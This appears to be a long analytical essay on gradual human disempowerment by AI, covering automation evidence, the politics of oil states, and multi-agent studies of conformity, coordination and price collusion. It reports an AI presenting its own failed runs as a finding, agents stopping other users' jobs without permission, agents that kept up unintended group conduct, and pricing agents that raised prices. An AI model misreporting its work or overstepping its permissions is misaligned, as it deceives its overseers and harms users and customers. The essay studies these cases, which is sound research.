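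The design is careful, but it compares people with only two models, which had much the same weakness. GPT-5.1 repeated itself even more than Gemini did, so it was unlikely to supply bold guesses. A model trained to give up on bad hints might replace the people. Human-only groups also caught up with the mixed groups in the last two rounds, so the mixed groups' advantage was mainly speed.

The game's rules also limited the harm from human mistakes. If a person guessed "giraffe", the score exposed the error at once and the group lost only one turn. When a radiologist overrules a correct AI reading, no score appears to correct her, so the damage lasts. This difference may explain much of the apparent conflict between the game and the two reviews. People can add more when they supply ideas and a reliable test picks the best, as with a chemist's proposed compounds in a laboratory, than when they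 have to judge the AI's answers unaided.

### What AI finishes without people

Published experiments lag well behind the technology. The word game used Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in June 2025, and GPT-5.1, released that November. These models were about 17 and 12 months old when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, which adds further delay. The agents that compiled it probably ran on newer models than most of those in the experiments they were reading about.

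The delay probably makes people's contribution look larger than it now is. In the 2024 data, combining people with an AI system tended to improve performance when the people were better than the system and to reduce it when the system was better. If that pattern holds, combining them will tend to reduce performance on each task where AI overtakes people. Nobody has yet tested this on a large scale with current models.

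More recently, some organisations have measured how much of their own work AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers handed over.

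OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the staff who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) attributed every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had worked ideas out in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI sells these systems, and its staff may be unusually keen on them, but the poll question was almost exactly the one a hiring manager would want answered.

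Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is harder to impress. In October it published a test of leading models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, marked by the standards it applies to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A second round in November included newer models, and again none of the six met the standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

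People are thus still needed at Epoch, but perhaps only until a model can do a given task acceptably. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. A person's contribution to a task can stay large while the share of requirements the model meets rises from 20% to 90%, and then disappear within a few months.

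Freelance work shows a similar trend from a lower starting point. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI system's work. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 about eight months later. Clients would still need a professional for more than four in five of the projects.

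None of these measurements tests for synergy. When an agent fails alone, the work needs a person or a better agent. When it succeeds alone, a person might still have improved the result, but OpenAI's figures don't measure that. To find out, a company would have to give the same tasks to agents alone and to agents with people, then compare quality and cost. Cost matters because a slight improvement may be worth less than the person's salary.

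### What a performance score leaves out

An average score can also hide the main reason for keeping a person involved. Suppose an AI system approves 10,000 payments, each worth €10 to a bank, and one of them sends €1 million to a fraudster. A clerk who checks every payment costs €2 a time and stops the fraud. The bank makes €80,000 with the clerk and loses €900,000 without her. But a trial on 100 of those payments would have a 99% chance of missing the fraudulent one, in which case it would show that the clerk cuts the bank's earnings by a fifth. Experiments with 30 judgements per person are badly suited to measuring the value of preventing rare, large losses.

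A clerk who checks for fraud is worth her wages only if she recognises it, and people do still catch things that AI systems miss. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when AI judges were tried in place of human ones on the Remote Labor Index, they put one AI system's success rate almost three times too high. On an architecture project, that system had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. Someone had to open the file in the right software to see this. But checking work this way is a skill that AI systems may learn, so competition will preserve people's role in it only while they are good at it and the firm itself would pay for the mistakes they prevent.

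The evidence moderately favours the gradual disempowerment view on whether society will go on needing people's work. In the experiments that have tested it, adding a person to a capable AI system makes the result worse on average, and the share of work AI finishes alone is rising quickly. This counts against Heylighen's expectation that intelligence will grow mainly through people and machines making up for each other's limits, though the word game shows that they sometimes do. The evidence is much weaker on timing, since Epoch's models failed every category of task and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the longer assignments. It also does little to weaken the more careful forms of the other two positions. Davidson already accepts that people may stop earning wages, and Törnberg wants people to keep authority over AI systems whether or not their involvement improves the output.

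Another reason to keep people involved in decisions is to preserve their authority, and this reason doesn't depend on how well they perform. A town council may plan roads less well than an AI system would, but residents can vote the council out. On the view that human interests include a continuing say, keeping that power is worth having some bad roads. A business has less reason to make this trade, because it pays for the slower decisions while the public gets most of the benefit. It can require a person to sign every decision but give her thirty seconds to read each one, so that her authority is only nominal.

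## Whether institutions serve people whose work they do not need

A bank can stop paying a clerk it no longer needs. Her government can't dismiss her, but it may have less reason to care how she lives if it no longer needs her work or her taxes. Kulveit and colleagues predict that, even in established democracies, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented and would lose less by rolling back their civil liberties. Their critics expect law, ownership and rivalry among the powerful to continue protecting people whose work is no longer needed.

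Rich democracies support tens of millions of pensioners, though few employers want them back. This seems to give the critics an easy example, but pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old too. Pensions are good evidence that a society of workers will look after people who have stopped working, but we can't infer much from them about a society in which almost nobody works. No country has tried that, and the nearest thing to a test is a state that lives on oil revenue.

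### What oil money does to governments

Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it is funded largely by income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, rather than by taxes on its citizens' work. Oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and several of their neighbours. According to the theory, a ruler with this much oil money can avoid taxing people, and people who pay no tax make fewer demands of the government.

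Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, giving each a democracy score from 0 to 10. Countries whose oil exports made up a larger share of the economy tended to have lower scores five years later, even after he accounted for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country already was. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait loses 1.5 points. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers.

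The estimated damage was greatest in poor countries. Ross's model implies that a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year would lose 0.93 points within five years of starting to export $10 billion of oil annually. With an average income of $8,000, it would lose only 0.16.

Ross also tested possible explanations for oil's effect on democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes tended to become more democratic, as the theory predicts. But including taxes in the model reduced oil's estimated effect by only 17%, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Including government spending reduced the effect by 7%, and including military spending reduced it by 6%. The tests are crude, but they suggest that the tie between taxation and representation, on which Kulveit and colleagues rely heavily, is a modest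 part of the explanation. Ross's tax measure also combines workers' and companies' payments, so it can't show whether a government that taxed only AI companies would behave like one that taxes its citizens.

Kuwait differs from Costa Rica in many ways besides oil, and any of them could explain why one is a monarchy and the other a democracy. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times, a method called country fixed effects. When Ross did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, a result he reported in a footnote.

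In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared countries with their own past, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold democracy back. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Countries produced very little oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 worth per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also took most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept worse terms, just as prices soared.

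The political pattern changed at about the same time. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without substantial oil production moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if "substantial" means $500 of oil per person instead of $100. The difference remained when each country was compared with its own past. Lall, who used a statistical method to handle missing data, also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy only after the nationalisations.

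Andersen and Ross also criticized the count of 53 countries. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil moved further toward democracy over the same period. The oil states' gains are therefore poor evidence that oil did no harm to democracy.

This history supports the drift view better than a simple correlation would. Oil did little to protect dictators while foreign companies took the profits, but seems to have protected them once the money reached the treasury. Higher prices and nationalisation came too close together to separate their effects, but both gave governments income that didn't depend on their citizens' work.

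If oil money keeps rulers in power, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries where oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Relative to the trend among oil producers, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points on a 100-point scale after 15 years, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests increased, but state violence did not.

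Andersen and colleagues are cautious about the cause, since other events could have coincided with the peaks. These countries also remained much less democratic than those without oil. The finding is still encouraging because it suggests that governments can become accountable again when they need their people. However, there is no obvious reason why AI profits would run out as oil does.

### Norway had its institutions first

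In 1995 Norway's fuel exports were 13.5% of its GDP, close to Syria's 15%, but Norway remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. Ross explains this by arguing that oil does little political harm in advanced industrial countries, and he also mentions Britain and the United States.

It probably also matters that Norway had democratic institutions before it had oil. When an American company found the large Ekofisk field in 1969, Norwegian men had been voting under universal suffrage for 71 years and women for 56. The country already had independent courts, strong trade unions and a capable civil service. Parliament later set up a fund for the state's oil income and adopted a guideline that limits how much governments spend from it each year. Norwegians also kept paying high taxes, so their government never depended on oil alone.

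Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that resource wealth may do harm only in certain periods and places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Venezuela's later turn to authoritarian rule weakens it as an example in oil's favor, but its democratic decades are still evidence against a simple rule that oil money ruins democracy.

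Much of the research also addresses a narrower question than the one AI raises. Ross's (2013) literature review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. But Kulveit and colleagues predict that working democracies will decay, and the survival of dictatorships is weak evidence for that. Norway is a more encouraging case for established democracies, since it suggests that institutions can withstand oil wealth if they are built before the money arrives.

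Norway's example is less reassuring about people who have lost their bargaining power. The country received a great deal of money that few people had worked for, but its hospitals, schools, army and fishing fleet still needed Norwegians.

### Votes given out of fear, and for other reasons

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that European elites gave ordinary people the vote mainly because they feared revolution. A frightened elite can offer the poor money, but the poor know that it can take the money back once the crowds go home. Giving them the vote makes the offer believable, because they can use it to defend their gains after the danger has passed.

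Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found some direct evidence for this in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), which maps the Swing Riots, the English machine-breaking that Jedlička also discusses. Constituencies near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, a year before the Great Reform Act widened the vote. Most of the rioters didn't get the vote, but they seem to have frightened existing voters into accepting reform.

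Need can work like fear. Britain abolished nearly all the remaining property tests for male voters in 1918, after conscripting millions of men.

But elites have also widened the vote when they had little to fear. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that many well-off Britons stood to gain from reform. Growing cities needed sewers and clean water, but politicians could win over a small electorate by handing out favours instead. A larger electorate made public services a better way to win votes. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though nobody expected them to revolt or fight in an army. They won it through years of petitions and campaigning, in a country where most men could already vote.

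This history implies that people without political rights will find them harder to win if AI lets governments do without their work and contain their protests. People who already have the vote are in a better position because, on Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the vote was meant to outlast the threat that produced it. They still aren't safe, however. In later work, the two economists also explain why elites sometimes take democracy away, which they are more likely to do when a coup carries little risk. Soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd make a coup riskier, and an automated army would remove that risk.

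### Where AI differs from oil

Oil states have always needed people, so AI is probably more dangerous than oil in this respect. The Shah of Iran spent much of the country's oil income on the military, but in late 1978 oil workers went on strike and cut off exports, and a few months later the army declared itself neutral. If an AI system had run the oil fields and the army, the revolutionaries would have had much less leverage.

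In other respects, the comparison with oil states may exaggerate the danger. Unlike oil, an AI system might help a citizen challenge her government. It could help her understand a budget, draft a legal complaint or find others with the same grievance, if she can get one that serves her interests and not the ministry's. AI companies, unlike oil wells, also have owners, staff and customers, and several of them may compete, so a government that taxed them would still depend on some people. But it would have most reason to please the companies, and whether this helps anyone else depends on who owns them.

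The Gulf states complicate the drift view in another way. Kuwait and Qatar have used oil money to give their citizens public jobs, health care and cheap energy, even though producing the oil requires very few of them. Those citizens have done well on a welfare view of human interests but badly on a view that requires a continuing say. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, yet they have fewer rights than the citizens do. Being needed protects people only if they can impose consequences on those who treat them badly. These countries need migrants as a group, but an employer can send home any migrant who complains and hire another.

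### When AI depends on people

AI systems also need people, at least for now, to run data centres and repair faults. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they needed them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model to find out when he would be right.

The model treats AI systems as families of copies that share software and infrastructure. Copies that earn more resources multiply faster. Each copy can put all its resources into multiplying or use a fraction *c* of them to help people, which slows its family's growth. If every AI family benefits equally when people prosper, the families that never help will gradually crowd out those that do, so dependence on people isn't enough by itself to make helpfulness last.

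The risk of a shared failure can make helping last. In each generation, which is one cycle of training and release, a fault or power cut strikes every copy in a family at once with probability *p*. People then decide which copies to restore. If they favour the helpful ones, helping is a slight disadvantage in normal times but keeps a family from being wiped out by a shared failure. Families that happen to help therefore last longer, even if no copy plans for this.

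When people offer restoration but no other reward, natural selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

*share = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p) × (a/h)/(2s − 1)*

Here *s* is how accurately people direct their help to helpful copies (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance), *a* is the family's ability to restore itself, and *h* is people's ability to restore it. A result below zero means no helpful behaviour. Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations and helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources.

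| Accuracy of people's help | AI's ability to restore itself, relative to people's | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 90% | None | 8% |
| 100% | One tenth | 10% |
| 90% | One tenth | 0% |

The result therefore depends on people being able to recognise and reward helpful systems, and on AI continuing to need people for repairs. In this example, small failures of both conditions are enough to eliminate helpfulness. Even when both hold perfectly, the systems still devote four-fifths of their activity to themselves.

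Lo and Zhao expect both conditions to come under pressure. AI systems that invest in repairing themselves may outgrow those that rely on people, and as copies multiply, people's capacity for repairs has to cover more systems. Finding out which systems are really helpful also takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. In the model, people have some protection if AI can't repair itself at all, because a shrinking human population repairs fewer systems, and AI declines too before it can drive people to extinction.

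The model is not based on data. It assumes that self-directed AI reduces human population growth, and it leaves out most of what companies and governments do when they decide which systems to run. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Still, the model captures a point that Butler missed and that the Gulf's migrants know well. People must not only be needed but also be able to give their help to those who treat them well and withhold it from those who don't.

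### Early signs

If people's work is becoming less necessary, the share of income paid to workers should fall. The 60% share that Kulveit and colleagues cite for the United States is a long-run average, so it is a poor guide to recent changes. The official measure of labour's share in American businesses outside farming fell by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, before modern language models existed. Economists have attributed that fall to foreign competition, older kinds of automation and the growth of a few very large firms. A further fall would therefore be hard to attribute to AI without evidence about which jobs had disappeared.

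Another possible sign comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude held between 12 and 19 December 2025. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. By this definition, a driver who forgets how to navigate because an assistant always gives directions is not disempowered, even though growing reliance is the whole concern in Oberman's example of a driver.

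A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

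The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users who regretted sending a message Claude had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice often don't come back to say so. However, another copy of Claude rated the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly easy test on a four-level scale.

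The study's most relevant finding is that, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. An AI company needs its customers, so it has a reason to please them, but pleasing them may mean telling them that their suspicions are right. The company's dependence on its customers then serves their preferences at the expense of their welfare. The study can't show whether people are losing influence over companies or governments, and its low rates are not evidence for or against the drift view.

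The evidence weakly favours the drift view on whether institutions will keep serving people they don't need. Governments seem to answer less to their people when their money comes from elsewhere, but the best evidence concerns dictatorships, and tax explains only part of the effect. The critics are right that law and the vote can outlast the conditions that produced them, as they did in Norway, though no government has yet been able to do without its people altogether. The practical difficulty for supporters of institutions is timing, because citizens will find it easier to win firmer rights over AI wealth, or a share in owning it, while strikes can still disrupt essential services.

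## Whether well-behaved AI systems make a well-behaved group

Citizens with firm rights over AI wealth would be safer from a government that no longer needed them, but they could still lose out if AI systems that each served their owners well had combined effects that were bad for everyone. People who think aligned AI and ordinary politics are enough expect such cases to be manageable. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment at one level does not guarantee alignment at the next, so aligned systems can form a harmful group, and even an aligned group can do harm once people, companies and governments react to it.

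The overfished port refutes any guarantee that this won't happen, but it doesn't show how often it does or how badly AI agents are affected. Researchers have begun to investigate these questions by studying agents that hear each other's opinions, share a limited resource or compete on price.

### Following the majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions. Every agent in a group ran on the same model. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of what all the others supported and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and nothing in the prompt told them to agree. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, but a few were harmless, such as pizza versus pasta.

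In almost every case, the agents' choices fitted the same curve:

*P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}*

P is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion. The group's balance of opinion, m, is the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. The agent's own leaning, h, is positive if it favours the first opinion. The pull of the majority is β, and when β is zero the agent answers at random. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Physicists use the same curve to describe magnets, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the others.

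When β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group picks its favoured option 60% of the time. That falls to about 6% when 90% of the group supports the other option (m = −0.8). Each agent that switches to the majority option also enlarges the majority that the next agent sees.

On average, the group stops moving when the balance of the agents' new choices equals the balance it already has:

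*m = tanh[β(m + h)]*

With the same values of β and h, this equation has three solutions.

| Balance of opinion (m) | Share supporting the favoured option | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 99% | Stays there |
| −0.20 | 40% | Moves away in whichever direction it is pushed |
| −0.93 | 3.5% | Stays there |

A group that starts evenly divided therefore ends up almost unanimous for the option its members favour. But if slightly more than 60% start with the other option, about 96% end up choosing it. Near the tipping point, chance can send a group of 50 either way. A large jury of Condorcet's independent voters, each right 60% of the time, would almost certainly reach the right decision by majority vote, but agents that follow each other can end up almost unanimously wrong.

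A stronger leaning removes the trap. As h rises, the tipping point and the wrong majority's resting point move together until they meet and disappear. This happens at

*h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)*

where artanh reverses tanh. For a β of 2, a wrong majority cannot last once h is above about 0.27, which means that an agent in an evenly divided group picks its favoured option about 74% of the time. For a β of 3, it would have to do so about 93% of the time. If β is 1 or less, no wrong majority can last. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula by starting groups with 95% of agents on the wrong side, and it correctly separated the opinion pairs on which groups stayed there from those on which they recovered.

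More than 60% of the opinion pairs were at risk for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, compared with about 60% for a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Smaller models tended to follow the majority less. On one pair where Gemma's groups could get stuck, groups running on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B always returned to their usual opinion.

Temporary pressure can also switch a group at risk to the opposite opinion, and the group can keep that opinion long after the pressure ends, even though no agent remembers it. Two groups with identical members can therefore hold opposite opinions because their histories differ, and testing each member alone would not reveal why.

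In this study, "misaligned" means only that a group has settled against the opinion it would have reached from an even start. The study does not test whether that default opinion serves human interests, and on many of the political pairs people disagree about which side does. If the default were harmful, conformity could just as well hold a group to a better opinion. The study also does not test whether agents would act on the opinions they report.

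Its design probably encouraged conformity too. The agents had no evidence except each other's answers, could reply only with an opinion, and ran with reasoning off or at a minimum. Agents that could look things up and argue might be harder to sway. Rewording the prompt didn't change the shape of the curve, but it moved some pairs into or out of the danger zone. I trust the result more as a warning about testing agents in isolation than as an estimate of how many groups will go wrong.

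### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

Agents that act for different people may have to pursue conflicting interests, as well as differing in their opinions. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user has a separate agent with a single coordinator that serves every user. It tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where users' requests competed for something scarce. In one set, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models. In another, programmers needed their fixes added to a product before a deadline. In others, patients competed for appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of friends or travellers shared a food order or a booking.

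Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, even when the agents could message each other. The table shows three of the results for Claude Opus 5.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent per user | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for software fixes | Share of the best achievable value | 81% | 92% |
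| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 71% | 84% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The same models ran both arrangements, so a lack of skill at the tasks can't explain the gap. Unlike the boats in the fishing port, which all did their jobs too well, many agents in the larger teams did nothing at all. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents in the software queue also rarely put the most valuable work first, whereas the coordinator nearly always did.

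The agents sometimes lacked information, but often they failed to use what they had. In the clinic scenarios, where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5's teams missed. In the group orders, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message appeared in its working context. This is partly a fault of the messaging system. When a rule blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were run again without the rule.

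Considerate agents can form a less successful group. In the computing-budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Yet runs with such interference usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without it. Perhaps the considerate agents left trivial jobs running while important ones waited. The comparison doesn't prove that interference caused the better results, and another AI model judged whether an agent had permission.

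Simple changes to the arrangement helped a great deal. Claude teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator once they had a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, firmer booking instructions raised Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%. The coordinator's 84% came from its ordinary instructions, so the comparison favors the teams, but it shows that separate agents don't inevitably fail.

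A single coordinator could also put its owner's interests ahead of other people's, a risk these experiments leave out. The researchers decided how much each job was worth, and the coordinator had no owner who stood to gain. A real clinic might tell its coordinator to favour profitable patients. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, warn that agents controlled by dominant companies would deepen surveillance, make it harder for users to leave and entrench those companies. They want agents that answer to their users. It may be worth accepting some waste so that people can have their own agents.

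### How prices rise without an agreement

Companies do not serve a common user, and the public usually benefits when they compete. Pricing software can weaken that competition even without any agreement between the companies.

Suppose two petrol stations at a crossroads each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €100 a day. If one cuts its margin to 8 cents, it draws 500 litres a day from the other and earns €120. Once the rival matches the cut, each sells 1,000 litres again but earns only €80. If the rival takes a week to respond, the first station earns an extra €140. If the rival uses software that responds within minutes, the first station gains almost nothing from the cut. If both owners know this, neither has much reason to cut prices, and drivers keep paying more than they would if the stations competed hard.

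Researchers could look for this effect in Germany because petrol stations there must report their prices, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Two of them explain the method in a shorter article with the same main title, Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures changed within four weeks, such as how often it changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

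Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways. A new and ambitious manager, for example, might buy the software and raise the station's margins for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted in place of each station's own decision, since head offices probably encouraged adoption for reasons that had little to do with any one station.

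They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. This suggests that the software did more than improve demand predictions, because better predictions would also have helped stations without rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then they were almost 40% higher than in similar markets where none had. At the crossroads, that would raise a margin of 10 cents a litre to almost 14. Where all the stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

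The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. An earlier working paper by Assad and others put the rise at 9% in markets with competition and at 28% where both of two stations had adopted the software. Researchers also inferred which stations had adopted it from how the stations behaved. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software company broke the rules. The case is relevant here because drivers can lose out even if nobody has broken the law.

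### Language models as price-setters

The German software came before modern language models, which need no special training to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 run rival firms for 300 rounds. The researchers told each copy to maximise its firm's long-run profit and showed it past prices and its own sales. The copies couldn't communicate and weren't told that their competitor was a machine. Prices consistently rose above the competitive level.

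A repeat of the experiment in early 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, gave similar results. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. The two agents charged 1.79 on average, 22% above the competitive price.

One possible reason is that some of the agents' notes contained warnings against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the GPT-4 runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with such a warning. The agent then charged more, by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. This effect is small, and few of the original notes mentioned price wars, so it can explain only part of the rise.

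A careful merchant might not notice any of this. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and its answer was no. Several merchants could rely on such assurances, ask the AI only for good prices, and together still overcharge their customers.

But high prices don't last in every market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with an open model, DeepSeek-R1, and varied the sellers.

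| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Patience matters because a price cut brings a gain now and a loss later. In the kind of model that Keppo and colleagues use, a single cut ends the high prices for good. A seller then does better by keeping its price high if

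*δ ≥ (profit from undercutting − profit at the high price) ÷ (profit from undercutting − competitive profit)*

Here δ is how much the seller values a euro earned in the next round, compared with a euro now. With the petrol stations' figures, and treating €80 as the competitive profit, the right-hand side is (120 − 100) ÷ (120 − 80), or 0.5. A station that valued a euro from the next round at less than 50 cents would cut its price, and one such station is enough to weaken the arrangement for both.

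Differences between agents don't always restore competition. Keppo and colleagues found that a larger and a smaller version of the model kept prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when the two agents had different instructions.

Prices also depend on how a company connects the model to its market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which buyers always choose the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices almost down to cost. Agents that set a new price every round after seeing the full price history could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary, and set a range of likely prices for many rounds at a time, moved toward the competitive level when they faced each other. When the researchers mixed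 different set-ups, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both stayed above cost. An inspector who read only the instructions and tested only the model could therefore miss the parts of the set-up that determine the price.

### Whether the agents were aligned to begin with

None of these studies started with fully aligned agents, so someone who believes that aligning each agent is enough can fairly object that they don't test that belief. An agent that abandons a sound opinion because others disagree is itself flawed, and better training might correct it. In the group orders, more than half of the Claude teams' runs included an unfounded claim about a person, as judged by another copy of Claude. The July 2026 incident among OpenAI's test agents doesn't answer the objection either, because some of those agents, according to Großmann, recognised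 that the group's conduct was unintended and continued anyway.

The objection works less well for prices. A pricing agent that earns its owner more money, without lying or breaking the law, has done what the owner wanted. According to Clark and Ershov, a company that adopts pricing software on its own initiative doesn't break competition law in most countries. Even if a truly aligned agent would also take customers' interests into account, competition would favour owners who replaced it with one that didn't.

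The reply also changes what "aligned" means. Großmann distinguishes between a system that departs from a target someone has set in advance and one that turns out to have caused harm. If every harmful result proves that some system was misaligned, no evidence could disprove the claim that aligned systems are enough. That definition also gives developers nothing to check before they release a system. Davidson's case relies on AI systems that faithfully serve their owners, and the pricing agents largely meet that standard.

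A direct test would increase the number of aligned agents in a group and measure whether the group behaved better. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) comes closest. It varied how many agents in groups of ten were instructed to behave ethically, and scored each group on an index of unhealthy collective behaviour. In English, having more of these agents improved the groups' scores by 1.8 standard deviations, but in Japanese it worsened them by 0.8. Only the improvement in English appeared in all three model families tested.

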